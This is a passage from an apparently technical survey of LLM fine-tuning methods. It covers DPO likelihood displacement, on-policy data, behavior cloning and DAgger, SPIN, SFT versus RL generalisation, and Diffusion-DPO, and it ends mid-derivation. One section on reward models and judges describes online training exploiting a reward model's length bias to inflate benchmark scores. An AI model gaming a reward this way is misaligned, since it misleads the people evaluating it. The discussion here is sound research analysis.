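In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe another way that probability can move to the wrong response, which they call the squeezing effect. Pushing down an unlikely response concentrates probability on whichever response was most likely before the update. If only C is pushed down in the three-response example, as if it were the loser of a pair, the logits change by +0.90 for A, +0.099 for B and −0.999 for C. After a step of size 1, A has 95.3% of the probability and B has 4.7%. C started with almost no probability, so nearly all of A's gain comes from B, which loses more than half of its share. Pushing down A by the same rule only lowers it from 90% to 88%.

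In the earlier DPO calculation, this effect disappeared because the current probabilities cancelled. They generally don't cancel in real responses, because each token after the first differing word has a different context. A losing response written by another model is more likely to contain tokens to which the learner assigns low probability, so squeezing is a specific reason to prefer the learner's own samples.

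Ren and Sutherland tested the prediction on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. During eight epochs of DPO on a fixed dataset, the log-probability of nearly every kind of response they tracked fell. The exception was the sequence made by picking the model's most likely token at each position, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63. To counter this, they ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones would start out less unlikely. This made the model slightly worse before DPO but better after it. After four epochs of DPO, its answers beat those of a model trained the usual way in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

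Later studies confirm that displacement is common, though not all of them measure the same thing. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test prompts as well as training prompts. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, tracked individual responses while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries for four epochs. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in every later one. DPO's win rate against the starting model fell from 51.8% after one epoch to 34.7% after four. With their alternative loss, which strengthens the regularisation on a response as its probability drops, the win rate stayed at about 51%, much more stable than DPO's but barely an improvement on the starting model.

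*ACPO* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, reports displacement because the implicit reward of preferred responses rose early and then fell to about +2. The reward was still positive, so these responses remained more likely than under the reference policy. This would not count as displacement under Razin and colleagues' definition, which compares the beginning and end of training.

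There is less agreement about the cause. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the problem to losing responses that the model already rejects easily, because DPO's weight does not shrink enough to suppress their noisy gradients. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where errors grow fastest when training lowers a response's probability. Both explanations are compatible with Ren and Sutherland's. Razin and colleagues point to a different property of the data, how similar the two responses in a pair are, and a dataset can have both problems.

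The harm from displacement depends on the task. If many answers are acceptable, the lost probability may go to another good one. That is probably not the case in maths, where few answers are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO made maths and reasoning worse. Keeping the preferred response's probability high doesn't fully solve the problem. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), an SFT term largely stopped that probability from falling, but the model still lost ability on tasks outside the training target.

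### Fresh samples and negative gradients

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, made an influential early attempt to separate two possible advantages over plain imitation: sampling from the current model, and lowering the probability of bad responses, which they call a negative gradient. PPO does both. DPO on a fixed dataset uses only the negative gradient, while repeated SFT on the best of the model's fresh samples uses only sampling from the current model. SFT on the preferred responses in a fixed dataset does neither.

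The first experiments used tasks with a known correct reward, based on length. In one, shorter responses were always better, so the best responses were ones that the starting model rarely wrote. In another, the best length was the dataset average. Each update used 64 responses, but between 64 and 256 were generated at a time to vary how fresh the data was. With the shortest-is-best reward, PPO learned faster on fresher samples, and DPO clearly did better than SFT trained on the preferred responses. With the average-length reward, neither fresher samples nor the choice of DPO over SFT made much difference. DPO on fresh samples did best when the target was far from what the model usually wrote. Fresher samples also helped two other algorithms in a more realistic test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

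Lengths form a continuum, so a model can approach the target in steps. When it gets rewarded for somewhat shorter answers, it starts to write even shorter ones. In the three-response example, no such intermediate steps lead to the best response, C, and sampling helps least with it because it is so rare. A maths problem on which every attempt scores zero has no intermediate steps either.

Tajwar and colleagues explained both advantages by the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises the forward KL, which spreads probability over all the good responses in the data. They proved that on-policy methods minimise a form of reverse KL, which lets the model quickly concentrate probability on a few good responses. For DPO-style losses they showed a weaker result, that probability taken from bad responses goes disproportionately to the responses that are already most likely. They presented this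 as a benefit, though it is essentially the squeezing effect. It helps if the most likely response is good, but in the example that response is A, the worst of the three.

The two ingredients are also hard to separate cleanly. With fresh samples, subtracting a baseline from the rewards makes some coefficients negative but doesn't change the expected update. It mainly reduces noise. The negative gradient in on-policy methods is therefore partly a way to get the same update from fewer samples, whereas in DPO it changes which policy training moves toward.

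Later tests support the advantage of fresh samples more clearly than the rest of the analysis:

- *3D-Properties* (2024) kept the DPO loss and varied only the source of the winner and the loser. Training was most stable and worked best when both came from the learner.
- Lanchantin and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that solved 47% of a set of maths problems. Offline DPO reached 54%, while GRPO and versions of DPO with refreshed samples reached 57% to 59%. The choice of loss mattered much less than the refreshing, and the samples did not have to be new at every step.
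- *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) split DPO's gradient into its positive and negative parts. On data like the training set, the positive part did most of the work and the negative part had no clear effect. On unfamiliar data, the negative part did shape the model, but only later in training.

The last result suggests that pushing down bad responses may matter mostly for generalisation, which is narrower than what Tajwar and colleagues proposed.

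### Does DPO's gradient vanish on unfamiliar responses?

Some researchers make a much stronger argument against off-policy data. They argue that DPO cannot learn from a preferred response that the reference policy would never write. Zhang and colleagues reason that the preferred response's implicit reward has its probability under the reference policy in the denominator. As that probability approaches zero, the implicit reward goes to infinity, so the weight $w_\theta$ goes to zero and the pair has no effect.

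DPO normally starts with the trained policy equal to the reference policy. The ratio is then 1, its logarithm is 0 and the weight is 0.5, whether the response has a probability of one in ten or one in $10^{60}$. A rarer response has a smaller numerator as well as a smaller denominator, so it is a mistake to shrink only the denominator. In the example, C gets its full push of $\beta/2$ even though it is the rarest response.

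Yang and colleagues make an earlier, more careful version of the argument. They grant that the weight starts at 0.5, but say that a single update can raise the implicit reward of an unlikely winner so much that the weight falls close to zero while the response is still too improbable for the model to produce. This could happen, but it needs a very large update. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls to 0.01 only when the winner's probability relative to the loser's has grown by a factor of about $10^{20}$. If that gain came entirely from the winner and was spread over 200 tokens, each token would become about 26% likelier. That is a substantial change for tokens that started at 50%, but a negligible one for tokens that started at one in a thousand. In the second case the argument is partly right, because DPO can fit the comparison long before the model would write anything like the winner.

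A softmax never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the KL penalty stays finite, although both groups also argue that it becomes infinite when the trained policy gives any probability to a response that the reference policy excludes. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of how unlikely the response was under the reference policy. Raising C's probability from 0.1% to 50% gives a KL divergence of about 2.8. If C had started at $10^{-60}$, the divergence would be about 68. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 14 would be enough to offset the resulting penalty.

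Yu and colleagues argue from the formula for the optimal policy instead of the gradient. If the factor that multiplies each reference probability is bounded, a response that starts with almost no probability will end with almost none. But how much it ends with depends on $\beta$. With the rewards in the example, the optimal policy gives C 0.6% when $\beta=1$ and 99.6% when $\beta=0.1$. With unanimous labels, DPO has no bound on the factor.

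Experiments don't support the claim of impossibility either. When Tajwar and colleagues ran DPO on responses by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, their Mistral 7B model became more likely to give the preferred responses, though it had already learned from other GPT-3.5 responses. Yang and colleagues did get better results by fine-tuning on corrected answers before DPO, but a vanishing gradient isn't needed to explain this. Fine-tuning teaches the corrections directly, so DPO then has to change the model much less.

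## Imitating human demonstrations

During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict the 50th token of a demonstration from the 49 tokens the demonstrator wrote before it, but when people use the model, it has to continue from 49 tokens it generated itself. Zhao and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a good response: the model must reach useful partial responses, and it must then give a good next token enough probability. SFT trains the choice of the next token, but only after partial responses that the demonstrators wrote.

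Robotics researchers have long studied the same mismatch in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's recorded actions without a reward signal. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's action from each recorded state, and SFT is behavior cloning with tokens as the actions.

### How small errors can compound

The classic argument against behavior cloning has three premises:

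1. The learner makes mistakes at a small rate, even in states like those in the demonstrations.
2. A mistake leads to a state that the demonstrations never showed, because the expert rarely makes that mistake.
3. The learner makes more mistakes in unfamiliar states, and these take it even further from the demonstrations.

Suppose the learner errs on 0.1% of steps. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, whether or not a mistake makes later ones more likely. The run would contain one mistake on average if mistakes didn't affect later steps, but 368 bad steps on average if the first mistake ruined every step after it. In the second case, a run of 100 steps would contain only 4.9 bad steps on average, so making the run ten times longer would produce about 75 times as many.

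Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate in states that the expert visits, let $T$ be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

$$\text{extra cost compared with the expert} \le T^2\varepsilon$$

Some tasks do show this quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite one in which each prediction takes the previous prediction as input, and an error rate of 0.1% can lead to about 284 mistakes in 1,000 predictions.

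### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which starts with ordinary behavior cloning. The learner then performs the task itself, and the expert labels every state the learner reaches with the correct action. DAgger adds these labels to the dataset, retrains the learner on everything collected, and repeats. The learner's mistakes therefore determine which states the expert labels. In on-policy distillation for text, a teacher model serves as the expert.

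The bound for DAgger replaces one factor of $T$ with a number $u$:

$$\text{extra cost compared with the expert} \le uT\varepsilon$$

$\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states the learner visits, and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The full guarantee also adds a constant and requires enough rounds of training. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows linearly with the length $T$. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again.

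In a kart-racing game, Ross and colleagues trained a simple steering controller on a human player's laps. With behavior cloning, more laps did not reduce the number of falls from the track, because the laps were all similar and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the player trained with behavior cloning often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed how to get free.

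Their third experiment, on recognizing handwritten words, is closer to text generation because the program used each predicted letter to help predict the next. Behavior cloning got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger got 85.5%. The words averaged only eight letters, so an early error could affect only a few later predictions.

### Does the error have to grow with length?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) challenged the conclusion that behavior cloning must get so much worse as tasks get longer. The classic analysis counts individual wrong actions and holds the error rate fixed as length increases. SFT's log loss instead depends on the probability of the entire response, so training fits the distribution of whole responses.

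For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, Foster and colleagues proved that $n$ demonstrations guarantee, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{reward lost compared with the expert} \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward for one run and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the run does not appear. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and a score between 0 and 1, the average score is within about 0.015 of the expert's with 99% confidence, whether a run has ten steps or 10,000.

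The proof bounds the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any point in a run. This chance is the same whether it is measured on the expert's states or the learner's, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. A departure can reduce the total reward by at most $R$, however badly the rest of the run goes. If errors are spread evenly across steps, longer runs need a lower error rate per step to keep this chance low. Longer demonstrations can make that lower rate possible because they contain more examples of the same behavior.

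The result depends on three conditions:

- The learner can represent the expert's policy exactly.
- The total reward has a fixed limit, as when a response gets one score at the end. If every step can earn a reward of 1, the loss grows linearly with length.
- The set of possible policies does not grow with length. Using the same weights at every position, as language models do, helps with this, but a longer task may still need a more complicated policy.

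Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also proved that no online method, including DAgger, can improve on behavior cloning for every set of policies, though online methods can still help in particular cases. They constructed a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger learns the correction from a few runs, while offline imitation has to learn the difficult first action. They admit the example is somewhat contrived.

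Human writers do not always answer a prompt the same way. The guarantee is weaker for experts who vary like this, and halving the error can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the gap between the learner and the expert did not grow noticeably as runs lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. It did grow with length in the one language task, where a small transformer had to close brackets in the right order. They explain that longer sequences require a more complicated expert, and they found that the size of the expert's weights, a rough measure of complexity, also grew. This is consistent with the theory, but the guarantee did not make performance independent of length in the task most like writing.

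The learners in these experiments had the same architecture as the experts, so they could in principle match them exactly. A language model imitating people probably can't, at least partly because the writers know things it doesn't. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that errors can again grow with sequence length in this case. Enough data and computation can in principle prevent this growth, but the paper proves a limit on how much any efficient algorithm can reduce it. The compounding argument therefore still holds in a weaker form, as a risk when the learner cannot match the demonstrators.

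### Mistakes that the model cannot take back

The case for training on the learner's own states also assumes that the learner can recover from mistakes. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that language models can, because they can only append tokens. Unlike a driver who can steer back onto the track, a model cannot delete a wrong name it has written in a summary. If that mistake has spoiled the response, even a perfect expert who took over could not repair it. In DAgger's bound, $u$ is then as large as possible, and DAgger loses its advantage over behavior cloning.

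The objection is strongest for short answers in which every word matters. A reasoning model works through a problem before giving its final answer, so it can note that an earlier step was wrong and redo it. The faulty tokens remain in the text, but they need not affect the answer. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each of 1,000 reasoning tokens and needs 30 more tokens to correct each mistake. Corrections would then add 30 tokens on average. If the model could not correct mistakes and any mistake led to a wrong answer, it would fail 63% of the time.

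Agents can often recover too, for example by editing a file after a failed test, but the recovery argument does not apply to irreversible actions such as sending an email.

Polished demonstrations contain no mistakes, so a model trained on them may not learn to correct its own. For that, it needs examples that include mistakes and corrections, or practice on its own attempts. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) provided some evidence on such practice in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on a card game in which a program checked each answer and the model could try again after seeing its earlier attempts and the program's feedback. When they tested the model under a changed rule, training with one attempt had improved the success rate by 0.48 percentage points, while training with up to ten attempts and the same amount of computation had improved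 it by 5.99. This fits the idea that models learn to correct mistakes by practicing on their own attempts, though the experiment doesn't separate that learning from the effect of having more chances to succeed.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations and then optimizes that reward, instead of copying the demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar applied this method to language models in *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), as did Wulfmeier and colleagues in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Swamy and colleagues cite both among the methods that outperformed ordinary next-token prediction.

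One version starts from the same formula for the optimal policy that DPO uses. Call the optimal policy for a reward $r_\phi$ $\pi_{r}$. Choosing the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable under $\pi_{r}$ means changing its weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

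Each reward update raises the reward of demonstrations and lowers that of the policy's own responses. Reinforcement learning then adapts the policy to the new reward, and the two steps repeat until they reach an equilibrium. Like DAgger, the method gives the policy feedback on its own responses, but it needs no expert to label them. However, the inferred reward has to score responses that may be unlike any demonstration.

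If the reward can be any function, $\pi_r$ can match any distribution that SFT can, and the best fit to the demonstrations is the same. Any advantage over SFT must therefore come from the reward being easier to learn than the policy, or from differences in how training finds the solution. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. A reward only has to identify paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to specify a direction in every cell. In a maze with 100 cells, one demonstration might pass through only 15, leaving a cloned policy with no training data for the other 85. A learner that has inferred where the exit is can work out the remaining directions by exploring.

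Whether writing resembles a maze in this respect depends on the task. Recognizing a good summary may be much easier than writing one, but recognizing the correct answer to a factual question requires knowing it.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns demonstrations into preference pairs. For each prompt, the demonstration is the preferred response and a response generated by the model is the rejected one. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, but uses DPO's implicit reward instead of a separate reward model.

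The pairs seem to add something that SFT lacks, since they also show the model what not to write. But Swamy and colleagues proved that a linear version of SPIN has exactly the same expected gradient as SFT. The linear version drops DPO's $\log\sigma$ and directly increases the difference between the log-ratios, which gives the update

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

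The reference policy is absent because it is frozen and has no gradient. The first term is the SFT update. The second is zero, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} = \nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

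The earlier example with three responses shows the same thing. Suppose the demonstration is C and the model writes A 90% of the time, B 9.9% and C 0.1%. When the model writes A or B, linear SPIN raises C's logit by 1 and lowers that response's logit by 1. When it writes C, the winner and loser are identical, so nothing changes. The average changes are −0.90 for A, −0.099 for B and +0.999 for C, the same as for SFT on C. Raising one probability must lower others, so SFT already makes the model's own responses less likely, and sampling a loser adds only noise.

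Practical SPIN instead keeps DPO's logistic loss, which gives less weight to pairs in which the model already favors the demonstration. It also trains in rounds, sampling losers from the model as it was at the start of the round. At the first update of each round, every pair has the same weight and the losers come from the current model, so the expected gradient is still SFT's, multiplied by $\beta/2$. After that, the losers come from an older version of the model, so the second term no longer cancels. It pushes the model away from that version, including from responses the model has already stopped giving. This push would have no limit with the linear loss, but the logistic weights shrink it as the gap between winner and loser grows.

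Practical SPIN may therefore still improve on SFT, but the proof shows that pairing demonstrations with fresh samples is not enough to do so. Any gain must come from the changing weights, the older samples or the path training takes. If the model matched the demonstrators exactly, winners and losers would have the same distribution, and a new round would begin with an expected gradient of zero.

### Does SFT memorize while reinforcement learning generalizes?

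Chu and colleagues compared the two methods on tasks that changed after training. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions, then had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Each task had a text version and an image version.

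The researchers started with a lightly fine-tuned Llama model with 11 billion parameters and trained it with either PPO or further SFT, using equal computation for each. The table gives the percentage of card problems solved or navigation steps chosen correctly under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After further SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
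| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning also did better when the images changed and the rules stayed the same. For instance, training on routes in New York with reinforcement learning raised the model's score on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

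In the rule tests, much of the difference between reinforcement learning and SFT comes from the SFT model getting worse. The gains from reinforcement learning in the card game are small. Without SFT first, every reinforcement learning run failed because the model wrote rambling answers that the program could not score. Starting from a model with too much SFT did not work either. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of fresh samples, because the model trained with PPO received scores and could revise its answers, while the SFT model copied fixed ones.

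The 1.3% is suspiciously low, since guessing among the allowed directions would do much better. One explanation is that the model could still find the way but kept answering in compass directions. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They trained a Qwen model to answer with "up", "down", "left" and "right", and it solved 98% of the puzzles. When the instructions replaced these words with numbers or letters, it solved none. They then kept the new instructions but accepted only the old words, and it solved 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles but was not following the instructions, which had never varied during training.

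Giving the four directions new random names in every training example raised success with unfamiliar names to between 84% and 92%. It did not help with harder puzzles. For those, the demonstrations also needed to include reasoning:

| Sokoban, Qwen model | Original task | Renamed directions | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT with varied names | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
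| SFT with varied names and reasoning | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

This is good evidence that Chu and colleagues' result depends on the demonstrations and not on SFT in general. It is weaker evidence that SFT is as good as reinforcement learning. The reasoning in the demonstrations came from another model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and Lin and colleagues kept only its correct solutions. Their reinforcement learning baseline also did poorly in places, solving only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles with a Llama model. In the card game with five cards instead of four, where that baseline worked better, it beat the best SFT version by 37% to 23%.

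Later replies also focus on the training data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning, and that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps old abilities instead of whether it gains new ones. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that a gap exists for models that process images, but proposes to close it by filtering the SFT data. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which training on incorrect reasoning improved performance on unfamiliar tasks.

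*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of data quantity. Reinforcement learning generates many attempts at each problem, so comparing it with SFT on a small set of demonstrations also compares different amounts of data. In experiments with Qwen models, SFT generalized much better when it received as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found. When its data came from the same total number of attempts, SFT generalized as well as reinforcement learning, and with a carefully mixed set of solutions it did better. But at that scale SFT no longer saves much computation in generating data, and few projects could pay people to write so many demonstrations.

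## How much better online training does, for text and images

Early studies of online and offline training often compared PPO with DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues did so in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) and found that PPO performed better. But the two methods differ in their loss as well as their data, so comparing them can't show how much the fresh samples contribute. A cleaner test keeps the loss the same and varies only how recent a version of the model generates the responses.

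### One training pipeline, several refresh rates

Lanchantin and colleagues ran this test at Meta on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. Their system holds two copies of the model, a generator that writes responses and a learner that trains on them. After every $s$ updates, the system copies the learner's weights to the generator. Training is fully online when $s=1$, offline when the generator never receives new weights, and semi-online in between.

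They trained on two tasks. In the first, the model solved competition maths problems and a program checked the final answers. Each DPO pair consisted of a random correct answer and a random incorrect one. In the second, the model replied to 1,000 opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations, and a fixed reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the replies. The highest-scoring reply became the winner and the lowest-scoring reply became the loser.

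The table gives accuracy on Math500, a standard set of maths problems, and win rates on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark in which a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The win rates are length-controlled, which means a statistical correction reduces the effect of the judge's bias towards long answers.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge |
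|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7% | 58.5% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1% |

(Two headings in the paper's main table of chat results seem to have changed places. A later table in the same paper lists 32.0 and 62.8 as AlpacaEval scores from GPT-4o.)

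Offline DPO achieved just over half of online DPO's gain on maths. On AlpacaEval, it achieved about half with GPT-4 as the judge, but only a quarter with GPT-4o. Periodically syncing the generator with the learner achieved nearly all of the remaining gain without fully online training. On maths, syncing every 100 updates was enough. With a batch size of 64, the learner could go through about 6,400 problems between syncs. On chat, syncing every 10 updates gave about 95% of the online gain with either judge. Syncing every 100 updates was too unstable on chat, perhaps because the learner made about three passes through the 1,000 prompts in that time.

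One result on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, fits this pattern less well. With GPT-4o as the judge, offline DPO scored 38.2, DPO with a refresh every 10 updates scored 43.0, and online DPO scored 50.4. Refreshing every 10 updates therefore closed only about 40% of the gap, though refreshing every 5 closed almost all of it. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO with a refresh every 10 updates scored almost the same as fully online DPO.

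The differences among the refreshed versions on Math500 are too small to rank them, since the standard errors are 1.1 to 1.3 points. Those errors reflect only the variation from sampling 50 answers per problem from each finished model, so a second training run with the same settings might differ by more.

The maths comparison also varied the reference policy, not just the generator. Online and semi-online DPO updated the reference during training, while offline DPO kept the starting model. Lanchantin and colleagues updated it because the model's shorter answers were more often correct at the start, and with a fixed reference, online DPO could keep shortening answers until they were far too short and accuracy fell. On chat, every version of DPO kept the same fixed reference, so the chat results are a cleaner test of fresh samples, although they depend on model judges.

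Online DPO also showed little of the likelihood displacement that is common in offline DPO, and adding an SFT term to counter it brought no benefit. However, the model's token choices became much less varied during online maths training. The researchers measured variety in the generator's answers, and in the offline run the generator was still the untrained model, so the lack of a similar drop there doesn't show that offline DPO avoids the problem.

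### What a reward model and a judge can hide

Online DPO on chat made the 8-billion-parameter model better at chat but worse at maths. Its AlpacaEval score, as judged by GPT-4o, nearly doubled to 62.8%, compared with 43.5% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine times as large. But its Math500 accuracy dropped from 47.4% to 35.0%, compared with 67.2% for the larger model.

The loss in maths was avoidable. Lanchantin and colleagues also trained a model on batches that mixed maths problems with chat prompts. A program scored the maths answers and the reward model scored the chat responses. The model reached 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval. Still, we can learn little from a rising win rate about abilities that the judge doesn't test.

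The judge may also share biases with the reward model. Athene-RM-8B tends to score long responses higher, and responses did get longer during online and semi-online training on chat. The researchers selected checkpoints using a length-adjusted reward, and both benchmarks also correct for length, but these corrections don't cover every bias the two models might share. Online training has more opportunity to exploit such biases because the reward model keeps scoring new responses, whereas offline training uses only scores for the starting model's responses. Some of the advantage of 23 to 30 points on AlpacaEval may therefore come from better exploitation of the reward model. The advantage of 5 points on Math500 is more reliable evidence, since the correctness of an answer doesn't depend on the judge's biases.

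### When another model writes the pairs

Refreshing the generator addresses the mismatch that builds up as the learner changes. In *CROCO* (May 2026), Zhang, Basirat and Elliott examined the mismatch present from the start when another model has written the data. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters, on 20,000 prompts in each of seven languages. For every prompt, a model wrote 64 responses and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the winner, and the response whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average became the loser. Earlier work on English had found that this choice of loser worked better than using the lowest-scoring response.

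EuroLLM wrote the responses in one version, and a smaller model, aya-3B, wrote them in another. DPO on aya-3B's pairs improved EuroLLM by at most 1.7 points in any language on a set of reading, knowledge and reasoning tests. Zhang and colleagues say this contrasts sharply with training on EuroLLM's own pairs and conclude that the gains require on-policy data.

Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. The gains from EuroLLM's own pairs were small too. The largest was 3.6 points, in Italian, and it became a loss of 1.3 when the model trained on all seven languages together. In Danish, joint training on aya-3B's pairs gained 1.7 points, while joint training on EuroLLM's own gained 1.1. The table shows the average change over the seven languages for models that trained on all of them together:

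| Method | EuroLLM's own responses | aya-3B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best response | 0.0 | −6.8 |
| DPO on pairs | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Which model wrote the responses mattered a lot for imitation (SFT) and very little for DPO. This is plausible, since SFT copies everything about a response, including the weaker model's mistakes and habits, while DPO learns from the difference between two responses that share most of those habits. But the experiment can't separate the effect of which model wrote the responses from the effect of their quality. EuroLLM scored 65.0 on the Danish tests before training and aya-3B only 48.4, and nobody tried training aya-3B on EuroLLM's responses.

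Zhang and colleagues also tried online DPO, but only on Danish. Offline DPO improved on the starting model by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and held that gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and fluctuated more. They suspect a feedback loop in which the model keeps generating new responses, trains on the reward model's scores for them, and so amplifies the reward model's biases. However, the online version chose its pairs from 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, and the researchers describe the result as only suggestive.

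The results of their open-ended chat tests also depended on the judge model. After aya-3B was trained with DPO on its own pairs, one judge chose the trained version over the original in 55.5% of English comparisons, and another did so in only 47.4%.

### Why images need a different calculation

Image generators raise the same questions about data, but the update needs different mathematics. Most of them are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove some of it at each of $T$ steps until an image remains. For training, a program takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

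$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises, so $x_t$ goes from a nearly clean image to nearly pure noise. The network takes $x_t$, the step $t$ and the text prompt $c$ as input, and learns to output a prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)$ of the noise $\epsilon$. The loss is the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2$.

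DPO needs the probability of each response. For text this is easy, because a finished response shows every choice the model made, one token after another. A finished image doesn't show which noisy versions came before it. Countless paths of denoising steps could end in the same image, and its probability is the total over all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c) = \int p_\theta(x_0,x_1,\dots,x_T\mid c)\; dx_1\cdots dx_T$$

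No practical method computes this integral, so ordinary diffusion training uses a lower bound on the log-probability, which reduces to the squared error in predicting the noise.

Wallace, Dang and colleagues used a similar route in Diffusion-DPO, their 2024 version of DPO for image models. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, set out the derivation, which takes three steps:

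1. Compare the probabilities of whole paths instead of finished images. A path's probability is a product over its steps, so its log-ratio to the reference model is a sum.
2. Nobody knows the path that led to an image in a dataset, so add noise to the image and treat the resulting noisy versions as the path.
3. Estimate the sum from a single random step, at the price of minimising an upper bound on the loss instead of the loss itself.

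The log-ratio at each step then turns into a comparison of squared errors. Write $\Delta_\theta(x)$ for how much better the trained model predicts the noise in an image than the reference model does:

$$\Delta_\theta(x) = \|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2$$

This plays the part of the implicit reward, and the loss has the familiar form:

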